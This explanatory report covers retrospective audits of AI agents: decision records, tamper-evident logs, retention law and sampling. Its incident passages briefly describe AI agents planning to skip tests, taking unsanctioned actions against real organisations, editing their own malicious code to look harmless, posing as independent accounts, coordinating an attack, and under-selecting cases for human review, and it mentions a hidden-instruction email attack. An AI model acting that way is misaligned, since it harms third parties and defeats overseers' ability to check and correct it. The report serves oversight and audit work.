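# Retrospective audit of AI agents' decisions: criteria, independent reviewers and the limits of review after the fact

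## What a retrospective audit of an AI agent is

A retrospective audit of an AI agent examines decisions the agent has already made and acted on, and assesses them against stated criteria. Auditors try to establish what happened, whether the agent's reasoning was sound given what it could have known at the time, whether any legal conclusion it drew is correct, and how confident they can be in their findings. The practice borrows from financial auditing and accident investigation. The need for it grew once organisations let AI systems send emails, move money and decide claims without a person checking each step.

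In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that plans and takes actions through tools such as a browser, a database or a payment system, with little human approval between steps. No single definition is generally accepted. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the methods page of a survey of 30 agent products, defines agents by a combination of autonomy, complex goals, direct interaction with the outside world, and the ability to handle loosely specified instructions. A chatbot that only answers questions would not qualify. An agent built for one office's paperwork would also be excluded, because the Index covers only general-purpose products, but it raises the same audit problems.

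The decision record is everything kept about one decision: inputs, actions, tool results, approvals, software versions and the reasoning trace. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls such records "decision journals" and includes in them the policy conditions in force and any human override. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model writes while working towards a decision. It can reveal misconduct. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's trace contained a plan to cheat by skipping the tests on its code. But a trace may also leave out what drove the action, so auditors have to check its faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the action, before they rely on it.

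### Accountability, auditability and auditing

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes accountability, auditability and auditing. Accountability is the goal, and it means that an auditor can determine whether the system followed its rules and who is responsible if it did not. A system is auditable if it produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence for an auditor to determine this. Auditing is the work of reconstructing what the agent did, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

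Their running example is an office agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on an employee's behalf. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have. The auditor has to find out what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible and whether the evidence can be trusted. Context is easy to underrate. Suppose the log records the database query and the sent email, but omits that a policy check blocked an earlier draft, that the agent retried with altered wording, and that a person approved the second attempt. Nobody could then tell a run that complied with the policy from an attempt to get round it.

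Nian and colleagues claim that no agent system can be accountable without auditability. This is nearly true by definition, because they define accountability by what an auditor can determine. Courts use the word more broadly, and may hold an agency answerable for a decision that nobody can reconstruct. A narrower but more useful result in the same paper is that if the log lacks even one field that a rule depends on, nobody can check that rule, however many events the log holds. For example, if a tool requires prior approval and the log has no field for approvals, the right finding is "undecidable from the record", meaning that the surviving evidence cannot show whether the agent followed the rule.

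Auditors also need a definite claim to check. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) asks them to fix four things before they open any record: the policy and its version, the actions and period in question, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. An auditor can do this for the claim that a person approved, in advance, every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March, but not for "Our agent is safe." The verdict is then that the claim is supported, contradicted or undecidable. Zhao states that this verdict concerns the stated policy and does not by itself settle legal compliance, intent or liability.

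Both papers deal mainly with rules that a machine could check. Many of the decisions people care about depend on less precise questions, such as whether a claimant should have known to report a change in her life, which can't be settled by checking an approval field.

### How an audit differs from testing, monitoring and appeal

The questions an auditor can ask about an agent depend on when the audit takes place. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for methods of auditing agents, divides the evidence by time. Before a run, the auditor has only the agent's configuration, which shows what the agent would be able to do. During a run, a monitor has access to the steps so far but not the outcome, and it has to raise the alarm early without raising it too often. After the run, the auditor has the whole trace and does forensic work, determining whether the run failed, at which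 step, and through what kind of fault.

Testing before release therefore shows how an agent tends to behave, usually in situations the testers made up, but not why it decided against a particular person. Live monitoring can stop a harmful action, which an audit never can, but Nian and colleagues point out that an allowed action still needs a trace and a blocked one still needs an explanation. Even with a complete trace, finding the faulty step is hard. On 126 failed runs in CatchBench, the best automated method identified it on the first guess 45% of the time, against 12% for random guessing. Later review also cannot restore evidence that nobody captured, which is one reason for legal duties to keep logs.

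An appeal also looks backwards, but it starts when someone complains about a decision and asks for a new one in her own case, which can cancel the debt. An audit starts from criteria and can examine cases that nobody has complained about. This matters for errors in people's favour, which rarely produce complaints and can last for years. According to iTnews' *Services Australia to document 40 years of business rules*, a software update in June 2010 introduced an error in Australian pension payments that went unresolved for a decade and led to overpayments of A$19.8 million. The agency had no process for calculating payments independently and trained its staff to trust the system's figures, so ordinary case handling was unlikely to find the error.

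Errors against people can spread just as widely. In Britain, flawed guidance at the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) led it to wrongly record 26,000 carers as overpaid, and it pursued some of them for debt. An appeal could clear only the carer who brought it, so finding the rest means going through 200,000 cases, which will take around two years according to the Public Accounts Committee's *DWP warned over extensive new bank account check powers*, a summary of a parliamentary inquiry. Neither episode involved an AI agent, but an agency would face the same kind of search if an agent misread a rule and applied it to thousands of claims.

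### Why the outcome settles little

A program that applies a fixed rule has either applied it correctly or not. An agent that weighs evidence reaches conclusions such as "these two people probably live together". Such a conclusion can be reasonable and still be false, or it can be careless and true only by luck, as when an agent infers a relationship from a shared postcode and the couple later admit to it.

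Decision analysts regard this as elementary, but people find it hard to apply. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one, a physician goes ahead with a heart bypass that kills 8% of patients. The students rated the decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the patient died, although they were given the same odds both times and had been told to judge the thinking.

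The original sample was only twenty students, but the effect has held up in larger studies. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version, and found a larger gap than in the original. The gap appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. In *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of survey answers from over 2,000 people, the average rating was 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure, even though the version with the bad ending put the risk of death at only 2%. An auditor who already knows that a tribunal rejected a repayment demand is in much the same position as those raters, and intending to ignore the outcome apparently gives little protection against the effect.

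Baron and Hershey still see two legitimate uses for outcomes in judging decisions. First, when a judge does not know what the decision-maker knew, a bad result is a clue that something was wrong with the decision. So the fuller the decision record, the less an auditor needs this clue. Second, results over a series of similar decisions help to show whether the probabilities were right. The agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. If an agent gives 80% to each of 50 conclusions, about 40 of them should prove right.

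Many decisions have no reliable list of right answers to check them against. Helzner (2026) faced this problem in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, which studies how language models sort insurance claims. Asking experts for the correct choices would have been costly, and the answers would have depended on which experts he asked. Scoring by outcomes would have measured the wrong thing, because outcomes depend partly on events the decision-maker can't control. Helzner instead tests whether a model's choices fit together in the way a stated standard of rational choice requires. This test helps when nothing else is available, but it is too weak on its own for decisions about people's rights because, as Helzner acknowledges, a fully consistent decision-maker can still disagree with every informed judge. An audit of such decisions must also examine the evidence and the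 law.

### Who orders an audit

The organisation that uses an agent, its deployer, usually wants to know whether to keep it, change it or switch it off. In July 2025 the DWP published an analysis of its own machine-learning model for flagging possible fraud in requests for benefit advances. The model sent too many older claimants and non-UK nationals for review. It was also about three times as good as random selection at identifying fraud risk, and the department decided to keep using it. These figures come from the National Audit Office's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error*. Regulators and public auditors, such as the National Audit Office, in turn examine the deployer, asking whether it kept to its rules and whether its own account of the system is right.

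Courts review an agent's decisions when someone disputes them, and they rule on whether the decisions were lawful. Such a ruling can end an entire scheme. Australia ran an automated system for welfare debts, known as Robodebt, from 2016 until 2020, when a federal court ruled the policy unlawful. *Robodebt*, by the public administration scholar Moynihan, reports that the scheme ended in a A$1.8 billion settlement and that nearly 381,000 people received compensation or had their debts reduced to zero. Because the policy itself was unlawful, a perfect log of every calculation would not have saved it.

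A developer that investigates an incident, as several did in 2026, mostly looks for causes it can fix. Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors (training, standing instructions and the code around the model), contextual factors (the task, the tools and the information the agent encountered) and cognitive errors, such as misunderstanding a request. When hidden text on a web page tricks an agent into leaking private data, the page is a contextual factor and the failure to filter such text is a system factor. The investigator needs activity logs, documentation of the system and details of its tools. Public incident databases usually lack the most useful of this material because reporting is voluntary and logs can be sensitive.

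### An invented case: the repayment demand

The following case and its figures are invented. An AI agent reviews 20,000 claims a year for a benefits agency and issues 4,000 repayment demands. One claimant must repay because she did not declare that she was living with a partner. The agent cited a shared address record and a shared utility bill in its reasoning trace. It put the probability that the two lived together at 0.85, that the law would then count them as a couple at 0.80, and that she should have known to report it at 0.70.

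Real agencies, at least in Britain, have been more cautious than the invented agent, which sends the demand itself. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* describes a trial in which a model helps to choose claims for review while staff make every decision. Even with staff deciding, only 21% of reviews find a payment error, according to research by the Administrative Fairness Lab, which worries about the strain on claimants whose reviews find none.

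The auditors may learn almost nothing from the outcome in this case. The claimant might pay because she accepts the debt or because she cannot face a dispute, and the agency's files could look the same either way. So the auditors have to examine the decision itself. The order of their questions matters because nobody can judge the 0.85 if the utility bill is missing from the file.

1. What information did the agent have when it issued the demand, which version was running, and did any person approve it?
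2. Is this demand typical, and how many of the other demands, and of the claims that ended without one, should the auditors open?
3. Do an address record and a bill justify 0.85, and do the three probabilities together justify a demand for money?
4. Did the reasoning in the trace produce the demand, or would the agent have issued it anyway?
5. Were the two a couple in law, should she have known to report it, and how confident can a reviewer be about either?
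6. Who is independent enough of the agency and the developer to answer these questions?
7. What can the claimant check for herself, for instance whether the other name on the bill belongs to someone who moved out years ago?

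## What must be recorded for a decision to be reviewable

In the invented repayment case, the auditors start by asking what information the agent had, which version was running and whether any person approved the demand. They can answer only if the agency kept the right records. To work out which records those are, Nian and colleagues begin with the verdict an auditor has to deliver. They write it as

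V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

where s is the action under audit, c the context in which the agent took it, ν whether it complied with a stated policy, r who or what was responsible, and σ the protection that the evidence had against tampering. Each part calls for its own kind of record, which gives five conditions.

### Five conditions for a verdict

To review a decision, an auditor needs a usable record of the agent's actions, which Nian and colleagues call action recoverability. The relevant actions are those such as database queries, payments, messages and approvals, rather than everything that happened inside the model. A log can list every one of them and still be nearly useless if it lacks detail. If it notes that the agent queried the address database but omits the search terms and the answer, the auditor can't tell whether the agent looked up the claimant or somebody else with her name. Nian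 and colleagues therefore separately measure the share of relevant actions that appear in the log and the share of necessary fields preserved for each logged action.

To record the context, c, a log must cover the whole run, including retries, blocked attempts and handovers between agents. A log that covers 90% of a run's phases might lack one step or a thousand, so Nian and colleagues also measure how much of the run falls in the gaps. They leave open the harder problem of how to interpret a missing phase. If a log has no approval phase, either nobody approved the action or nobody recorded the approval. Telling these apart may require explicit markers at the start and end of each phase.

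A reviewer can reach the compliance verdict, ν, only if the record contains every field that the policy depends on. This condition has the most awkward consequences, and the next subsection discusses it.

Responsibility, r, is usually a chain. A person instructs an agent, and the agent hands part of the task to another agent or an add-on, which calls an outside service. Logs tend to record whichever component acted last. The chain can also link supposedly separate runs, as happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise in July 2026. In 10 of them, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the internet. One agent left public messages on GitHub, a code-sharing site, explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. An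 auditor with only the log of a later run might see where the agent found an account, but not who had created it or why.

Finally, σ requires intact evidence. The other four conditions depend on this one, because a detailed log is no help if someone has secretly edited it.

Under this definition, a system is auditable when each measure passes a threshold suited to the deployment. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have no empirical guidance on where to set the thresholds. Until such guidance exists, a deployer could call almost any log sufficient, so auditors would do better to ask which rules they can check.

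### How one missing field makes rules undecidable

Nian and colleagues formally prove that a single missing field can leave a rule undecidable from the record. A rule is decidable only if the log preserves each field needed to decide it for at least one step that could bear on the rule. They say the result isn't deep. It follows almost directly from what "decidable" means, but it is easy to forget when a log runs to millions of lines.

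Suppose the invented agency requires a caseworker to approve any demand above £1,000 before it goes out. For each of its 4,000 demands, the log holds the amount, the recipient, the time of sending and the full reasoning trace, but it has no field for the approver. If 1,400 of the demands exceed £1,000, the auditors can't tell whether the agency followed its rule for any of them. The agency could truthfully announce that the audit found no violations, but this wouldn't be evidence of compliance, since the auditors couldn't have found a violation from the log. A critic who claimed that all 1,400 demands went out unapproved would have no evidence for that either.

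The other 2,600 demands show that the proposition is a little too strict. A demand for £300 complies whether or not anyone approved it, but read literally, the proposition makes the rule undecidable there too, because the approver wasn't recorded. Auditors should assess each case separately and call the rule undecidable only where the missing field could have changed the answer.

The gap also affects every other rule that mentions the approver, such as a rule that nobody may approve a demand in a case they opened themselves. If the agency has 20 rules and three depend on the approver, 85% remain decidable, but the three that don't are the ones about human control over the agent.

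The auditors should look beyond the agent's own log before they conclude that a case is "undecidable". Caseworkers' emails or the case system's login history may show who opened the file and when.

### How large the gaps are, and the cost of closing them

Nobody has a good estimate of how many deployed agents would meet the five conditions. Nian and colleagues offer indirect evidence in three sets of results.

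A scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, using a tool that inspects code without running it, produced 617 security findings, 269 of them rated critical. Nearly two thirds concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The scan did not measure auditability directly, but the argument is that if a tool accepts any input, the record of what it did is hard to trust. The total may overstate the number of real flaws. Only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier, and when a later version examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, it classed 615 of 680 raw findings as likely false positives. The scan therefore gives some reason to expect poor records in open-source projects, but it doesn't show how poor they are, and it did not cover commercial systems.

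The evidence on delay is better. A program called Aegis intercepts a model's tool calls before they run. It checks each call against policy, then allows it, blocks it or sends it to a person, and writes a signed record. Over 1,000 consecutive calls it added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls took no more than about 23 milliseconds extra. A language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond, so no user would notice. The paper gives 8.3 milliseconds as the time for checking and tamper-evident records together, but its breakdown does not include signing, which may add more. Even a delay several times longer would hardly matter. A more practical problem is that Aegis wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls, and in a busy agency somebody would have to deal with those.

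The remaining experiments test what auditors can recover when the logs are gone. The method hides a statistical signal in each agent's choice of words, which someone with the key can detect later. In teams of four to six agents, it assigned 82% to 87% of the text to the right agent. In a test that removed all agent identifiers, attribution accuracy at the level of whole agents was only 22% to 24%, although rival methods reached at most 4%. The signal helps auditors identify who wrote what, but it doesn't show whether anyone approved an action, and it must be built in before the run.

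The paper notes that all three tools come from the same research group. That group has not yet used them to fully audit a deployed system. The results are reasonable evidence that keeping good records is practical, but they don't yet show that an audit based on them reaches the right verdict.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside witnesses

The agent itself may tamper with the record. In the July incident, one agent submitted malicious code to a software project and, after someone publicly challenged the code, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. AISI could still work from its transcripts of the runs, but an auditor with only the public page would have seen the edited version.

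The basic protection is a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint of fixed length. Changing a single comma changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two texts that share one. In a hash chain, the system computes each fingerprint from the new entry together with the previous fingerprint:

h₁ = H(entry 1)
h₂ = H(entry 2, h₁)
h₃ = H(entry 3, h₂)

If an employee of the invented agency alters entry 2 so that the log lists a utility bill the agent never opened, the entry will produce a different h₂, which no longer fits the stored h₃. Anyone who recomputes the chain will find the break.

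An employee who controls the whole log can easily get round this by recomputing every fingerprint from h₂ onwards. Digital signatures make this harder. The system signs entries with a secret key, and anyone can check the signatures with the matching public key, so a person without the secret key can't produce a convincing replacement. But the agency probably holds the secret key itself, so it could sign a false chain.

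This is why the log needs an outside witness. At regular intervals the system sends its latest fingerprint to another organisation, which stores it with the date and doesn't need to see the log entries. If the witness received h₅₀₀ on Tuesday, and on Friday the agency produces a log with a different h₅₀₀, somebody has rewritten the log.

The agency has to set this up in advance. Signing an old log protects it from that day on, but as Nian and colleagues point out, the signature can't show that nobody changed the log earlier. Even a witnessed log may contain entries that were false from the start. To guard against that, the agent can run inside protected hardware that issues a signed statement of exactly which code and settings the agent is running, which is called attestation. The key that signs the records is tied to that statement, so only the stated program can produce the signatures,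 though that program may still behave badly.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) turns these protections into one of three scales for grading an audit's independence. The other two cover who controls the auditor and what technology the auditor shares with the agent.

| Grade | Kind of record | Who could still falsify it unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
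| 0 | The agent's own account | The agent, its operator or the provider |
| 1 | Ordinary logs under the provider's control | The operator, the host or the provider |
| 2 | Signed records with an outside witness | The provider, by writing a false entry in the first place |
| 3 | Records produced in attested hardware | Someone who breaks the hardware's protection |

The audit's evidence as a whole gets the grade of the weakest record its conclusion depends on. If the demand depends on a witnessed address record and an editable note of a phone call, the evidence gets the note's grade.

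Nian and colleagues have a four-level scale that runs from freely editable to signed, with a signed hash chain at the highest level. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the same chain gets only grade 1 if the operator keeps it without a witness. This stricter scale suits an audit better, because the operator is often the party whose conduct is in question.

### Intact records of only part of what happened

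A record can pass all these checks and still mislead, because they detect tampering but don't measure how much the record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite evidence from Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure. Hillier's register contained 4,734 observations of 3,413 public addresses. He had to exclude 82 addresses because the reading may have been partial. In 74 of these cases, the instrument had returned exactly 8,388,608 bytes, the most it could read. The fingerprint of a page cut off at that point is valid, and a witness could vouch for it, but it covers only the first part of the page.

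Hillier also found 298 pages whose fingerprint had changed between observations. The length was unchanged in 294 of them, so a check that compared only lengths would have missed almost every change.

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose that every record on which a conclusion depends should declare its scope: whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what was left out and why. Under their rule, a record without this declaration supports conclusions only about the part observed. They keep scope separate from the evidence grades because a record can be fully protected but partial, or complete but stored in a file that anyone can edit.

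In the invented case, the address database might return at most 50 entries per search when 63 match the claimant's building. The log would hold 50 genuine entries, signed and witnessed, but not the one showing that the supposed partner had moved out, which was among the missing 13. With a declaration that the search stopped at 50, an auditor would know to run it again.

Hillier's figures come from web pages and don't measure how often agents work from truncated data. The rule also works only if the system detects that its reading was cut short. Otherwise it will report a partial reading as complete, so auditors should be careful with results that stop at round numbers.

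### What developers and deployers should keep

Ezell and colleagues give the most practical list of what investigators need. They call for logging the inputs and outputs of each component of the agent, not just the model, because the fault may lie in the code around it. For example, a filter might have removed a document before the model saw it. The logs should include the standing instructions, the user's request, any outside material the agent read, its reasoning trace and its actions, all with timestamps and identifiers.

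They also ask developers to record the exact model and system versions, the change history, and settings such as the random seed, so that an investigator can rerun the agent under the same conditions. The version number alone may not be enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander mention a package of safety rules that shipped with most of its rules not loaded and no warning, and conclude that the record must show the configuration actually in force during the run.

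For tools, Ezell and colleagues want a record of what the agent tried to do, what the tool returned, what errors occurred, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after use. People tend to overlook the tool's state. An address database, for example, will have changed by the time auditors open it a year later, and if nobody kept the agent's search results, the auditors may blame it for ignoring an entry that did not exist when it searched.

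Much of this is too sensitive to publish, so Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in an incident report from what a company should keep for investigators who ask. A report can contain redacted logs, but investigators may need the full ones. Their example is EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Public advisories explained what could happen, but an outsider could not tell from them alone whether the model had failed to recognise the hidden text as hostile or had recognised it and complied, and these two failures need different fixes.

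Outsiders may also see the reasoning only in summary. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026), a blog post about the AISI case, describes a figure from AISI's technical report in which a passage of the agent's reasoning is labelled "MODEL REASONING (SUMMARISED)". In that passage, the agent plans to delay a comment from a second fake account so that it will look independent. It is unclear from the label whether the developer gave AISI only this summary or someone shortened the text for publication.

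Auditors need to know whether a record is the original or a summary. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world, and the answer to such a question can depend on a few words of hesitation that a summary would drop. A summary is in effect a partial observation, so the declared-scope rule suggests that the record should state that it is a summary, who or what produced it, and whether the original survives.

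Independent investigators can sometimes get access to raw traces, even those of a company's internal agents, at least when the company agrees. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board to coordinate an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's premises over a total of six days. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, they had about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files. OpenAI could redact non-public information from the report, so outside readers saw less than the investigators did. Whether a raw trace is faithful has to be tested separately.

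### Legal duties and retention periods

Records are useful for review only if they still exist when someone asks for them. Ezell and colleagues report that, as of 2025, Anthropic stored business customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years where it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let approved customers sign agreements under which the companies stored nothing by default. An agency that relied on its supplier's copy could therefore lose the record before a claimant had found an adviser.

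Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act sets a minimum by requiring systems classed as high-risk to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include public authorities' decisions to grant, reduce or reclaim benefits, so an agency in the EU using an agent like the one in the invented example would have these duties.

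These obligations do not apply yet. An amendment adopted in June 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems, which are AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Ghanem and Al-Bander, who give these dates, point out that Article 12 does not require tamper-evidence. An agency could comply with a log that its own staff can rewrite, which is grade 1 evidence. They find the same gap in the British government's risk management toolkit of September 2026, which calls for logging but not for protection against changes.

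Six months is also short for decisions about money. The Australian pension error went unresolved for ten years, and a repayment demand may concern payments made long before the agent ran. The Act's wording about a suitable period allows a longer one, but a cautious legal department may treat the six-month minimum as a reason to delete records.

### Privacy and cost

There are good reasons to delete records. The invented claimant's file shows where she lives, what she earns and who she may be sleeping with. It also names the other person on the utility bill, who may never have dealt with the agency at all. A complete log gathers all this in one place and keeps it for years, which makes a leak worse and conflicts with the principle in European data protection law that organisations should hold no more personal data than they need. Storage also costs money. The 8.3 milliseconds cover only the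 moment of recording, and none of these papers measures how much a full log would cost over several years.

Nian and colleagues suggest selective recording, redaction, encryption and storing fingerprints in place of content, but concede that they have not shown which of these leaves enough information for an audit. Fingerprints are the least adequate on their own. A stored fingerprint can prove that a bill the claimant later produces is the one the agent saw, but a reviewer cannot recover the bill's contents from it if nobody kept the bill.

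Ghanem and Al-Bander would require tamper-evidence only for the records on which a conclusion rests. This works well for repayment demands, because the agency knows beforehand which records those are: the address search and its result, the bill, the three probabilities, the approval and the letter. It works less well for an agent with a loose task and an open internet connection, because the relevant records are harder to predict. Before July 2026, for example, few people would have listed an agent's edits to its own GitHub comments among the records worth protecting.

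Ezell and colleagues therefore propose keeping everything for an initial period and extending that period when an investigation begins. The initial period would be longer where the stakes are higher, for example when agents help with financial decisions. For routine official decisions, the agency can combine the two approaches. It can protect the short list of essential records strongly and keep them for a long time, and delete the rest, which is bulkier, sooner unless somebody raises a dispute. In the repayment case, the agency should keep the essential records for at least as long as the claimant can challenge the debt.

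## Choosing which decisions to examine, and how many

Suppose the invented benefits agency has kept good records of all 20,000 claims its agent reviewed in a year, 4,000 of which ended in a repayment demand. If reviewing one file properly takes two hours, a single caseworker would need more than 20 years to review them all. So the auditors have to either read only some of the files or have software read everything. If they read only some, how they choose those files limits what they can claim about the rest.

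| How auditors choose | What they tend to find | What they can claim about all decisions |
|---|---|---|
| At random | Common errors of any kind | An error rate, with a margin |
| At random, with extra cases from risky groups | Errors where someone expected them | An error rate, after reweighting |
| From complaints | Errors that hurt people who know they can object | A minimum number of errors |
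| By machine scan of every record | Rare errors that leave a recognisable trace | Little, unless they know how much the scan misses |

### How many cases to draw at random

Financial auditors have used samples for decades. *AS 2315*, a standard from the PCAOB, the US body that oversees company auditors, defines sampling as applying a procedure to less than 100% of the items in order to evaluate some characteristic of the whole.

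Say the auditors draw n demands at random and find no errors. If a share p of all demands were wrong, the chance of drawing n good ones in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Auditors can claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below p once that chance is 5% or less:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

For an error rate of 5% this gives 58.4, so the auditors need 59 clean cases. For 1% they need 299. The confidence level means that if the true rate were p or higher, auditors using this method would wrongly pass the agent at most one time in 20. An agent that passes can still make errors. A rate just below 5% would mean almost 200 wrong demands out of 4,000, and a rate just below 1% almost 40. The formula does not include the total number of demands, so 59 clean cases would support the same claim about 400,000 demands.

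The auditors should fix the sample size before they start. One error in 59 cases raises the ceiling on the error rate from 5% to about 7.8%. To allow one error and still claim a rate below 5%, they need to plan for 93 cases. Auditors who plan for 59 and extend to 93 only after finding an error give the agent two chances to pass, and an agent with an error rate of exactly 5% would pass about 7.5% of the time.

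These sample sizes assume that reviewers recognise every error they see. If they catch only 80%, an error rate of 5% looks like 4%, so the condition becomes 0.96ⁿ ≤ 0.05 and the required sample rises from 59 cases to 74. The sample of 299 rises to 373. Larger samples can compensate for random oversights, but not for a mistake built into the review. PCAOB guidance warns that an auditor can examine every item and still miss errors, either by using the wrong procedure or by failing to recognise what is in the documents. A reviewer who never checks whether the supposed partner had already moved out will miss that error even after reading all 4,000 files.

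Random samples also often miss rare faults. If one demand in a thousand is faulty, a sample of 300 has about a 26% chance (1 − 0.999³⁰⁰) of including a faulty one. The chance is nearer 27% here because the auditors won't draw the same demand twice. For a 95% chance of including at least one of the four faulty demands, they would have to open about 2,100 files, more than half the total.

### Claims that ended without a demand

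For many questions, sampling only from the 4,000 demands would miss the mistakes among the other 16,000 claims, which ended without a demand. The agent may have overlooked a partner who had moved in, which the claimant is unlikely to report. Or it may have found that the agency was underpaying a claimant and closed the file without telling her, so she wouldn't know there was anything to object to.

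The Australian auditing standards board (AUASB) requires auditors to select samples so that every unit in the population has a chance of selection. Auditors who draw only from the demands give 80% of the claims no chance. The list they draw from may also be incomplete. According to PCAOB guidance, confirming the debts a company has recorded can't be relied on to reveal debts it left out. Similarly, if the agent skipped a claim entirely, the claim may be missing from the agent's log, so the auditors should draw from the payment system's list of claimants.

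A sample of 299 from all 20,000 claims would include about 60 demands. If the auditors found no errors, they could conclude that the error rate was below 1% for the claims as a whole, but only below about 5% for the demands. To conclude that it was below 1% in each group separately, they would need 299 cases from each.

### Taking more cases where the risk is higher

Auditors often want to examine more of the cases where errors are more likely or do more damage. They can do this and still estimate the overall error rate, as long as every case could be selected and they know each case's chance of selection.

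In the invented agency, 1,400 of the 4,000 demands exceed £1,000. Suppose the auditors draw 200 of these and 100 of the 2,600 smaller ones, and find 20 errors among the large demands and two among the small. The sample's error rate, 22 in 300 or 7.3%, overstates the rate for the whole agency because large demands make up two thirds of the sample but only about a third of all demands. Applying each group's error rate to all the demands in that group gives about 140 errors among the large demands and 52 among the small, a total of 192 in 4,000, or 4.8%.

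Anthropic used this kind of reweighting to study training episodes in which a model excused reckless or dishonest acts on the grounds that its environment was only simulated. It graded a sample of episodes from families of tasks and weighted the results by the number of episodes in each family. During the training of Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's models, the behaviour appeared in about one in 4,000 episodes (0.025%), mostly in a subset of tasks where the model operated a computer through its screen. A plain random sample of 300 episodes would have had only about a 7% chance of including even one case.

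Weighting works badly when the auditors are wrong about where the risk is. If the agent's worst errors concern small debts, a sample weighted towards large debts contains fewer of those errors than a plain random sample of the same size. If the auditors pick the files that look suspicious, without known chances of selection, they may find plenty of errors but can't use them to estimate the total number.

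### Why the agent should not draw the sample

An agent told to send a random 1% of its cases to a person may send too few. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, gave four models 1,008 customer requests each and told them to select about 1% for human review, at random and regardless of content. That would be about ten requests, but Claude Sonnet 5 chose two, GPT-6 Luna four and Gemini 3.8 Flash none.

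GPT-6 Sol chose nine requests, almost exactly the right number, but it did not choose them at random. Each request carried a long random identifier, and the model tended to select requests with very low identifiers. In a repeat with new requests, it chose 17 of the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1% of the range, and none of the other 990. An auditor who checked only the selection rate would not have noticed anything odd. Anyone who knew the rule and controlled the identifiers could have kept a request from being reviewed.

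Telling the models not to use the identifier or any other field made them select nothing. Giving them a random number with each request worked, and all four models followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. Only six of those numbers required a review, so the test is weak evidence of how reliably agents would handle rare selections over a long period. It is simpler for the agency to draw the sample with ordinary software that the agent can't influence.

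### What complaints can and cannot show

Unusually good figures on complaint-led review are available for American health insurance, although they do not concern AI agents specifically. Medicare Advantage plans, which are publicly funded but privately run and mainly for people over 65, often require approval before treatment. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* reports that patients or their doctors appealed 11.5% of refusals that year, and that insurers partly or fully reversed 80.7% of those appealed.

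Insurers reversed four in five of the refusals that were appealed, but that figure probably overstates how often refusals in general are wrong. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, a report by the US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), examined a random sample of 250 refusals from one week in June 2019. It found that 13% of such refusals concerned requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Most of the gap between the two figures probably comes from who appeals, although they also come from different years, and an insurer may reverse a refusal because the doctor has sent new documents.

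Appeals alone give only a very wide range for the share of refusals that were wrong. In 2024, insurers reversed about 9% of all refusals, and 88.5% were never appealed. Even if every reversal corrected an error, the share of wrong refusals could have been anywhere from 9% to 98%.

Complaints still help auditors decide where to look. The HHS inspector general's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (June 2026) covers denied admissions to skilled nursing facilities. According to PALTmed (2026), a medical association for long-term care, patients and providers appealed 18% of these denials, and insurers reversed 95% of those appealed. A reversal rate that high is a strong reason to draw a random sample from the denials nobody appealed.

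Auditors who pick cases by their bad outcomes miss failures in decisions that appear to have gone well, so the sample should include some of those decisions. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues examined logs from a test in which agents handle airline customers' requests, and found kinds of failure that the pass-or-fail scores had not shown.

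### Anthropic's scans of its own transcripts

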